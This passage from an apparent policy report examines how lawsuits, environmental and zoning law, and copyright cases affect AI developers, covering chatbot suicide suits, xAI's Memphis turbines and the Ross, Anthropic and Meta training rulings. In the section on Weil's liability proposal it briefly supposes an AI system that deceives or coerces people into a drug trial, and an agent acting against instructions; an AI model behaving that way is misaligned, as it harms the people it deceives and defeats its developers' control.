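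In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia to pick and eat mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not bring a product liability claim against the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be a product. A chatbot resembles both the book and the charts, since a company designs and tests it like a machine but its output is words. Chatbot companies also argue that the First Amendment protects those words as speech.

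The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

### Garcia and Raine

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida. She alleged that one of its chatbots had drawn him into sexualised conversations and encouraged his death, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed both of them before they started the company and later rehired them.

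In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build its models into the service. Patients had tried a similar argument against DuPont, though nobody had accused DuPont of helping to design the jaw implant.

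The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the same defendants settled four other cases. No jury heard Garcia's evidence, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's ruling, which other judges do not have to follow.

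The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI's software could block requests for copyrighted material but the company chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied causing it. In its filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

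Raine's case is now part of a larger proceeding. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. By July there were about two dozen claims, and the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The judge approved the claimants' lead lawyers in August.

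On 14 October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) and its co-counsel filed four more suits, which they expect to join the others. The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately. The states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety and of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will be considering many of the same claims in parallel. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Of all the claims in these suits, this count relates most directly to how companies develop AI.

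### What the companies changed

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Pop-up message directing users who mention self-harm to a suicide helpline |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate, more restricted model for users under 18 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, including hours when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | No more open-ended chat for users under 18 |
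| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates users' ages and restricts those who seem to be minors |

Lawsuits clearly influenced some of this. Character.AI announced its helpline message in the week that Garcia sued. OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. But regulators and legislators were also putting more pressure on the companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from several chatbot companies. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and on 28 October two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. Garcia's case probably made the company act sooner, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the threatened legislation.

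These changes affect deployment, mostly among teenagers. Nobody has shown that a lawsuit delayed a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within four months of the Raines' complaint, and in October 2026 it began rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous agents, while dozens of claims were pending. The attorneys general complain that the company has rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of several suits, from ChatGPT, but newer models had replaced it and the company said few people still chose it. A lawsuit might have prompted a few extra weeks of testing that no outsider noticed, but there is no sign of a longer delay.

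This is partly because most claimants want money and safer products. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Two Texas families asked a court in December 2024 to take Character.AI offline until the company had fixed its defects, but they did not get that order. The most direct order against a chatbot company in these cases concerned a single user. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

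Large verdicts could change companies' decisions. Juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta and Google in 2026 over harm from social media, and thousands of similar claims are pending. Wilf-Townsend argues in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) that courts move too slowly to guide the industry, but also that uncertainty about liability may lead health-care companies to avoid AI tools. That would resemble the implant case, because companies would give up risky uses while the models themselves kept improving.

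### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to apply liability to the AI models themselves. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from the problem that, under ordinary liability, a company cannot lose more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion would lose the same amount in a disaster that did $500 billion of damage as in one that did a hundred times as much, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. After the worst disasters, there might also be no courts to sue in.

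Weil proposes using punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers in advance for the risk of a catastrophe. Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless conduct. In one of his examples, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Compensation would cover their injuries, but the episode would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, without knowing that the harm would stay small.

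If such a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 100 million people, and each life were valued at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use, the expected cost would be $100 billion. If the developer also expected to pay $1 billion in compensation for smaller failures of the same kind, courts would have to add $100 in punitive damages to every $1 of compensation to make the developer bear the full risk. Weil would add these damages only when preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the chance of the disaster, which would rule out cases such as a chatbot's bad tax advice.

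Weil also proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that a claimant would not have to prove carelessness. Legislators would require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Weil thinks judges could adopt this strict liability rule and the new kind of punitive damages without a statute, because judges made most of this law.

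### Objections to the proposal

Weil's punitive damages address the problem of collecting compensation after a catastrophe only if smaller accidents happen first. If a model behaves well until it causes a disaster, there will be no earlier case in which a court could charge the developer for the risk. Weil accepts this limit and presents liability as one policy among several. He also stresses that developers who expect to pay damages can change their behaviour before anyone sues. But they would have to believe that courts would award damages of this kind, and no court has yet done so.

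Claimants cannot easily sue before harm occurs, because federal courts require an injury that has happened or is imminent. Lawyers were doubtful about such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (September 2026).

The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the example above needs an award of a hundred times. The Court had earlier upheld an award of 526 times the actual loss, in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage than it did. Weil's argument also rests on harm that could have happened, but a court would have to extend the *TXO* reasoning a long way, from a dispute over oil and gas rights to the possible deaths of millions of people who are not parties to the case.

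Causation is already the main dispute in the chatbot cases. OpenAI says that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It has also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Strict liability would not help, because a claimant who no longer had to prove carelessness would still have to prove cause. Weil wants courts to take a broad view of which harms a developer should have foreseen, so that it could not avoid liability just because it had not predicted the exact sequence of events. This approach works best for loss of control, when an agent acts against instructions, no human decision intervenes and the company's logs record each step. It works less well for misuse. If someone used several models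 and a library to make a biological weapon, a claimant might never establish which of them had made the weapon possible.

Some insurers have asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary liability policies, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, urge governments to decide those requests quickly. If insurance is optional, an exclusion leaves the developer to carry the risk. But if the law requires insurance, a developer that can't find an insurer can't deploy its model, so insurers would in effect decide which models can be deployed. Weil is comfortable with that result. If nobody who has studied a system will insure it at a price the developer can pay, he takes this as evidence that the system is too dangerous to release. But insurers might also refuse because they have no past losses from which to calculate a price, as happens with many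 new technologies, including safe ones.

Legislators might step in after such a refusal. In the 1950s American insurers would cover a nuclear power plant for at most $60 million, and manufacturers would not build reactors on those terms. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability for an accident at $560 million.

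## Environmental and planning law: nuclear reactors in 1971, AI data centres now

The Price-Anderson Act solved the reactor makers' insurance problem, and by the end of the 1960s American utilities had ordered dozens of reactors. In 1971 a court held up their licences under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which had taken effect on 1 January 1970 and covered federal projects of every kind. Before a federal agency takes a major step that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a power plant, NEPA requires it to publish a detailed statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency may then go ahead even if the statement predicts harm. The Supreme Court wrote in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

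NEPA therefore mainly delays projects. If an agency skips the study or does it badly, opponents can ask a court to block the project until the agency does the study properly, but they cannot use the Act to make the agency reject the project.

### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The Atomic Energy Commission licensed American reactors. Calvert Cliffs, a plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, would draw cooling water from the bay and return it warmer. Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, noted in 1971 that the commission had traditionally looked only at radiation. The commission published its first short policy on the new Act in April 1970 and a revised one that December.

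Under the revised policy, the commission's staff would write environmental statements, but licensing boards could ignore them unless somebody objected. Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation in hearings announced before March 1971, fourteen months after the Act took effect. On water quality, the commission would accept another agency's certificate instead of making its own assessment.

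Local opponents sued, and on 23 July 1971 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for them in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971). Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts could make agencies comply with the Act's procedures. The commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to object. It had to consider the environment at every important stage, and weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs even where the plant met another agency's standards. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a comment published the next month, described the ruling as a warning to every federal agency.

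The commission did not appeal. It rewrote its rules, which then covered plants already under construction. That December another court stopped it from letting the Quad Cities plant in Illinois start at partial power without an environmental statement. Congress worried about power shortages, and in June 1972 it let the commission issue temporary operating licences.

The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* attributes a 17-month halt in major licensing actions, ending in May 1972, to the ruling. But that halt would have begun in December 1970, when the commission was still revising its policy and the court had not yet heard the case. The ruling can account for only about the last ten months. NEPA may still have caused the rest, since the commission was working out how to apply the Act and opponents were already challenging its approach.

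### How much of nuclear power's decline the ruling explains

Reactor orders rose during the episode that the society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, calls a "regulatory nightmare". Utilities placed 21 orders in 1971, 38 in 1972 and about 40 in 1973. If the ruling had deterred buyers, orders should have fallen in 1972. At the end of 1973 the country had 199 nuclear plants operating, under construction or under contract.

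Orders collapsed soon afterwards, to four in 1975, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The most likely cause was slower growth in demand for electricity. Electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, and utilities had ordered plants expecting that to continue. Electricity use barely grew in 1974, after the oil crisis, and then grew at less than half the old rate. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants, even though those did not need a licence from the commission.

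Higher interest rates made delays more expensive. A utility borrows for years before a reactor earns anything, so each year of delay adds $60 million in interest on a $1 billion debt at 6 per cent, and $120 million at 12 per cent. Safety rules also became much stricter, particularly after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Regulators required changes to plants that were already partly built.

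NEPA contributed to these later delays by giving opponents more issues to raise in hearings, and each extra month was expensive. It is hard to say how much it contributed. France had no comparable ruling and built dozens of reactors after 1974, but it also had a single state-owned utility, cheap state-backed credit and little fuel of its own. The ruling probably caused delays of up to a year for plants that were close to getting a licence, but it probably did little to end the reactor boom. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors opened in 1975 and 1977 and still run.

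### Laws that apply to data centres

Frontier developers train their models in very large data centres, but NEPA seldom applies directly to these buildings. Most stand on private land and need no federal licence, so there is no federal decision whose environmental effects an agency must study. The courts have also become less strict about these studies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how much a study must cover.

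Data centres need several other permissions. Local governments use zoning to decide what owners may build on their land. A large source of air pollution, such as a gas power plant, needs a permit under the Clean Air Act before construction. The grid operator must also agree to a connection, which now often takes the longest. All three are permission rules, like the one that grounded commercial drones, but none of them depends on whether the computers will store hospital records or train a frontier model. Unlike product liability, though, these laws can affect development, because nobody can train a model in a data centre without power.

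### xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first large data centre, Colossus, in an old factory in South Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The grid could not supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), the company began operating there in June 2024 and installed 35 turbines without a permit. Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*, reports that it first applied for permits about six months after the turbines started, and that they had no controls for smog-causing pollution.

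County officials said an exemption let the turbines run for up to 364 days. Fortune (2025) reported that June that a lawyer at the centre, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, had replied that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. On 2 July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines. The NAACP appealed, but the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one in December, according to the Memphis Flyer. The dispute ended with fewer turbines and a permit for those that remained, but the data centre ran throughout.

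For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI put the computers in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator was in charge. In July 2025 the Mississippi regulator told xAI that its turbines would not need an air permit, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that turbines like these do need permits. The NAACP sued in April. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, that the 27 turbines in the complaint are half a mile from homes and could emit 19 tons of formaldehyde and more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

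The company kept adding power while the case went on. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines with about 1,775 megawatts of capacity, enough for more than 1.4 million homes. In May the NAACP had asked the court for an injunction to shut the turbines down, and its lawyers expected a ruling within six weeks, according to the Mississippi Free Press. The turbines were still running in September.

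Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, argued that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", the DeSoto County News reported. In June, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked the court to let the federal government join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss the case. The department argued that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

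Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on 19 October. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit (Moltzen 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources", that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court, and that Congress could constitutionally let private groups enforce the Clean Air Act (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The last holding matters because neither the state nor the federal government wanted to enforce the Act here.

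The penalties alone are unlikely to change what the company does. They can reach $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. The energy-data firm Cleanview, which Gaffney cites, estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year for each megawatt. At that rate, the 495 megawatts in the complaint would earn $5–6 billion a year. Uber made a similar calculation about fines.

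An order to turn the turbines off would be different, but it may come too late. The state approved 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* reports that the state upheld that decision in November after two days of testimony. xAI, now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, expects to finish the permanent plant early in 2027 and stop using the trailers. There is no sign so far that the Clean Air Act has delayed Colossus 2. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 was the world's largest operating AI data centre, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment.

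### The Digital Gateway

In Prince William County, Virginia, opponents stopped the Digital Gateway, which would have put 22 million square feet of data centres on about 2,100 acres beside the Manassas National Battlefield Park, a Civil War site. Supporters called it the largest development of its kind in the world and expected it to bring the county hundreds of millions of dollars in tax revenue.

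All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026) dates the idea to late 2020, when landowners who wanted to sell to data-centre developers approached members of the county board. The board first had to change the county's long-term plan, which it did in November 2022. In December 2023 it rezoned the land so that two developers, QTS and Compass Datacenters, could build.

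Residents sued, arguing that Prince William County had not properly advertised the rezonings before the public hearing, as Virginia law requires. A trial judge agreed in August 2025 and ruled the rezonings void, and the Virginia Court of Appeals later upheld the ruling. On 2 July 2026 QTS dropped its appeal to the state's Supreme Court, which ended the project (Soisson, 2026, *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center*).

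The case turned on a notice rule meant to tell neighbours about any rezoning, so the courts never decided whether data centres belonged next to a battlefield. The county could in principle have advertised again and held another vote, but the politics had changed in the two and a half years since the first one. Five days after QTS gave up, the board unanimously rejected another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). A delay under NEPA works similarly. The agency can correct its mistake, but by then the money, the market or the officials may have changed.

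Neighbouring Loudoun County has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world. Until March 2025, developers could build them in many areas "by right", without asking the county board. The board ended that right, and developers are now suing over its refusals. Key (2026), in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, reports two such suits on 4 December.

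The Digital Gateway's developers depended on one county board and one piece of land, whereas xAI had two states to choose from and a federal government willing to defend it. xAI also benefited from installing its turbines before arguing its case, because a judge who ruled against it would have to switch off a working data centre. The Digital Gateway's opponents won before any data centre was operating on the site.

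### Dublin's grid and the moratoria

Ireland restricted new data centres by limiting their connections to the electricity grid. Data centres used 5 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 per cent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, and most of them are around Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether the local network was already strained, and whether a data centre could generate its own power, before offering it a connection. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, then in effect stopped offering data centres new connections around Dublin, and said it did not expect to resume until about 2028.

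Consumption kept rising, by about 10 per cent in 2024 alone, because companies that had already signed connection agreements were still filling their buildings. A limit on new connections therefore takes years to reduce growth. In December 2025 the regulator adopted a new policy that allows connections if the data centre provides generators or batteries to match its demand. Newcomers in one region thus faced a long delay and must now pay more to connect.

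American moratoria are usually shorter. A moratorium is a temporary ban that a government imposes while it writes permanent rules. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's wells. Counties in Georgia, Indiana and elsewhere have adopted similar pauses. By early 2026 legislators in at least six states had proposed statewide moratoria, and in April Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, partly because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill.

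Local governments can resist data centres more easily than they could resist Uber. Uber's riders lived in the cities that wanted to ban it. A chatbot's users are spread across the world, and closing one data centre does not visibly affect them. The people who live near a data centre get noise, power lines and sometimes smog, but few permanent jobs.

### Blocked projects and total computing capacity

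The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. It counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the following three months. Only $18 billion of the first total was blocked. The rest was delayed, and many delayed projects eventually go ahead. The totals also use developers' announced values, and some of those projects might have failed anyway for lack of money, power or tenants.

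Heatmap, a news site that covers energy, counted cancellations instead. It found that at least 25 data centres were cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024, and estimated that they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is roughly five times the power used by the computing equipment at Colossus 2.

The effect of local opposition still has to be weighed against very fast growth in AI computing capacity. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If local opposition permanently removed a fixed share, *s*, of all new capacity, and sales kept doubling every nine months, the industry would reach any given level of sales 9 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months late. That is about six weeks if opposition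 removes a tenth of new capacity, and a little under four months if it removes a quarter.

The real delay is probably smaller, because chips that cannot go to one site can go to another. After the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project in August 2025, its developer continued on land outside the city, with a cooling system that did not need the city's water. Moving a project costs money and takes some months, but Heatmap would count it as cancelled at the first site and might miss it at the second. Nobody has followed enough cancelled projects to say what share of them moved.

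The growth rate Epoch reports for AI computing fell from about sixfold in 2023, but that happened before most of the cancellations, so they cannot explain it. The cancellations could still slow growth later. Epoch's figures run only to mid-2026, and a large data centre takes a year or more to build, so some of the projects that residents stopped in late 2025 would not have opened yet. Local opposition has stopped some data centres and may have raised costs for everyone, but it has not visibly slowed AI computing as a whole. It could matter more if power became so scarce that companies ran out of alternative sites.

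### Overrides, on-site power and electricity bills

Governments that want data centres have begun to remove these obstacles. On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, to look for categories of project that they could exempt from full NEPA studies, and to offer federal land. The Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The order does little for a developer facing a county zoning board, since the federal government has no general power over local zoning.

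States can override local rules on data centres. A West Virginia law of April 2025 prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified. In Ireland in 2022, councillors in South Dublin voted to stop new data centres in their area, and a government minister ordered them to reverse the decision. These overrides resemble the state laws that cancelled local ride-hailing rules.

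Developers also avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, as xAI did. They need air permits if they use gas turbines, but the wait is often shorter. The decision also moves from a grid operator, whose engineers may say that no capacity exists, to a state regulator, who may want the investment.

Electricity prices have made overrides politically riskier. American data centres now use 4 to 5 per cent of the country's electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects 9 to 17 per cent by 2030, according to Gaffney. Utilities may spread the cost of new power stations and lines over all their customers, so people who live nowhere near a data centre can end up paying. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, as the law firm WilmerHale describes in *The 2026 Midterms and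 AI*. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* in the newsletter Transformer. Local races still matter because county boards and state utility commissions make many of the decisions about land and power.

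## Copyright and the training of AI models

Zoning and power rules apply to a data centre whatever its computers do, but copyright law applies to the training itself, because nobody can train a language model without copying text. A developer downloads and stores books, articles and web pages, then removes duplicates and clutter and saves a cleaned copy. The developer converts this copy into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. During training, the computers load the tokens in batches and the model predicts each token from those before it. A program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more likely. The finished model does not store the books as readable text, but it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often in the training data.

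Only the copyright owner may make copies of a text, so a developer infringes copyright when it first stores the text, unless the owner agreed or a defence applies. Congress did not have language models in mind when it rewrote American copyright law in 1976, so the law's effect on them is accidental. Wilf-Townsend cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies by May 2026. The companies mainly rely on fair use, which the Hudson Institute, a think tank, has called "the only question that really matters" in these cases.

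Judges apply the same four factors as in the Betamax case. The first is the purpose of the copying. A use with a different purpose from the original, which lawyers call "transformative", favours the copier, and developers argue that extracting statistical patterns from a novel is nothing like reading it. The second is the nature of the work, since fiction gets more protection than factual writing. The third is how much of the work was copied. Developers copy whole works, which normally counts against them, though a judge may accept this if the purpose requires it. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original. A model could hurt that market by reproducing an article, depriving the owner of a licence fee, or helping people produce thousands of competing works. Judges disagree about which of these harms count.

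### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a legal question in ordinary English and get back the relevant passages from judgments. The main American database for legal research was Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters. Court judgments are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of each legal point in a judgment, and link each one to the passage it summarises.

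Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for training and Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then hired the company LegalEase to write roughly 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant as answers. The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross was therefore indirectly training its program on how Westlaw's editors had matched legal points to passages.

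Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross shut down its service in 2021, before any court had ruled on fair use, and blamed the cost of the suit. DuPont had spent ten years winning its implant cases, but Ross, a start-up, could not afford even the early stages of a lawsuit.

The case continued after the product was gone. Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, decided in 2023 that a jury should settle most of it. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use (Bibas 2025). He also let Ross appeal immediately. At the appeal hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer told the judges that the ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit 2026).

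On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling, becoming the first American appeals court to decide whether AI training could be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough to protect because editors had to choose which points to summarise and how to word them.

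On fair use, the judges accepted that training "arguably" gave the headnotes a slightly different use, since Ross never showed them to anyone. But TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the opinion as calling the use "minimally transformative at best", because Westlaw and Ross both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could also have written its own questions from about ten million free judgments, and Brinsa quotes the court as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying".

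Ross argued that it had taken very little, since the 2,243 headnotes were about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million. The judges replied that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them. Only the nature of the headnotes, which were published and mostly factual, slightly favoured Ross. The effect on the market counted against Ross, because it had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw and some law firms had switched. The court also mentioned that Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of use.

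The opinion notes that Ross's program was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judgments. That leaves room for argument about chatbots. Within ten days of the ruling, a rights holders' group published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, which favours broad fair use, responded to the ruling with *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), which argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The reasoning about purpose seems most likely to hurt specialised tools that replace the source their makers copied. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use to write code, plan holidays and summarise their own documents.

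Ross said in October that it would ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026). The usual deadline falls in late December 2026.

Thomson Reuters had used its own headnotes to train an AI search function for Westlaw. In 2023 it bought Casetext, another start-up with an AI legal research tool, for $650 million. The suit removed one competitor and probably did little to delay the technology, which other firms were also developing.

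### Two Californian rulings in one week

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that companies had made fair use of books when they trained language models on them. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* notes that both rulings concerned models that did not substantially reproduce the works they were trained on.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the Claude chatbot in August 2024. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning books the company had bought was also fair use. But he held that building a permanent library of pirated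 copies was not fair use, whatever Anthropic later did with them.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued over books that Meta downloaded from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed that training was transformative, but he thought its effect on the market mattered more. One person with a language model can produce countless romance novels or magazine articles, and these might crowd out human-written ones even if none copies a sentence. Lawyers call this market dilution. Chhabria thought the theory would often defeat a fair use defence, but he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had barely argued it and had offered no evidence for it.

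Alsup had rejected the dilution theory. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well because the children may later write competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't account for how much text a model can produce. The disagreement matters because a developer cannot prevent dilution by filtering its model's output. If appeals courts accept the theory, training a model could infringe copyright even if the model never repeats a line of its training text.

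### What Anthropic paid

Alsup's ruling on pirated copies left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors represent a class of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate libraries, and the parties settled that September for $1.5 billion.

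The final class list had about 482,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files. Many files were duplicates, and owners generally have to register a work with the Copyright Office early enough to claim statutory damages. The table compares the range of statutory damages for the listed works, for all seven million files, and for the articles in the newspapers' case against OpenAI, which is discussed next.

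| Claim | Works | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,460 | $362 million | $72 billion |
| All pirated files Anthropic downloaded | 7 million | $5.3 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| Articles in the newspapers' case | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $1.62 trillion |

Anthropic paid about $3,100 a work, four times the minimum and 2 per cent of the maximum. No court would have awarded $72 billion against a company of its size, but even a small chance of an award near that figure made settling attractive.

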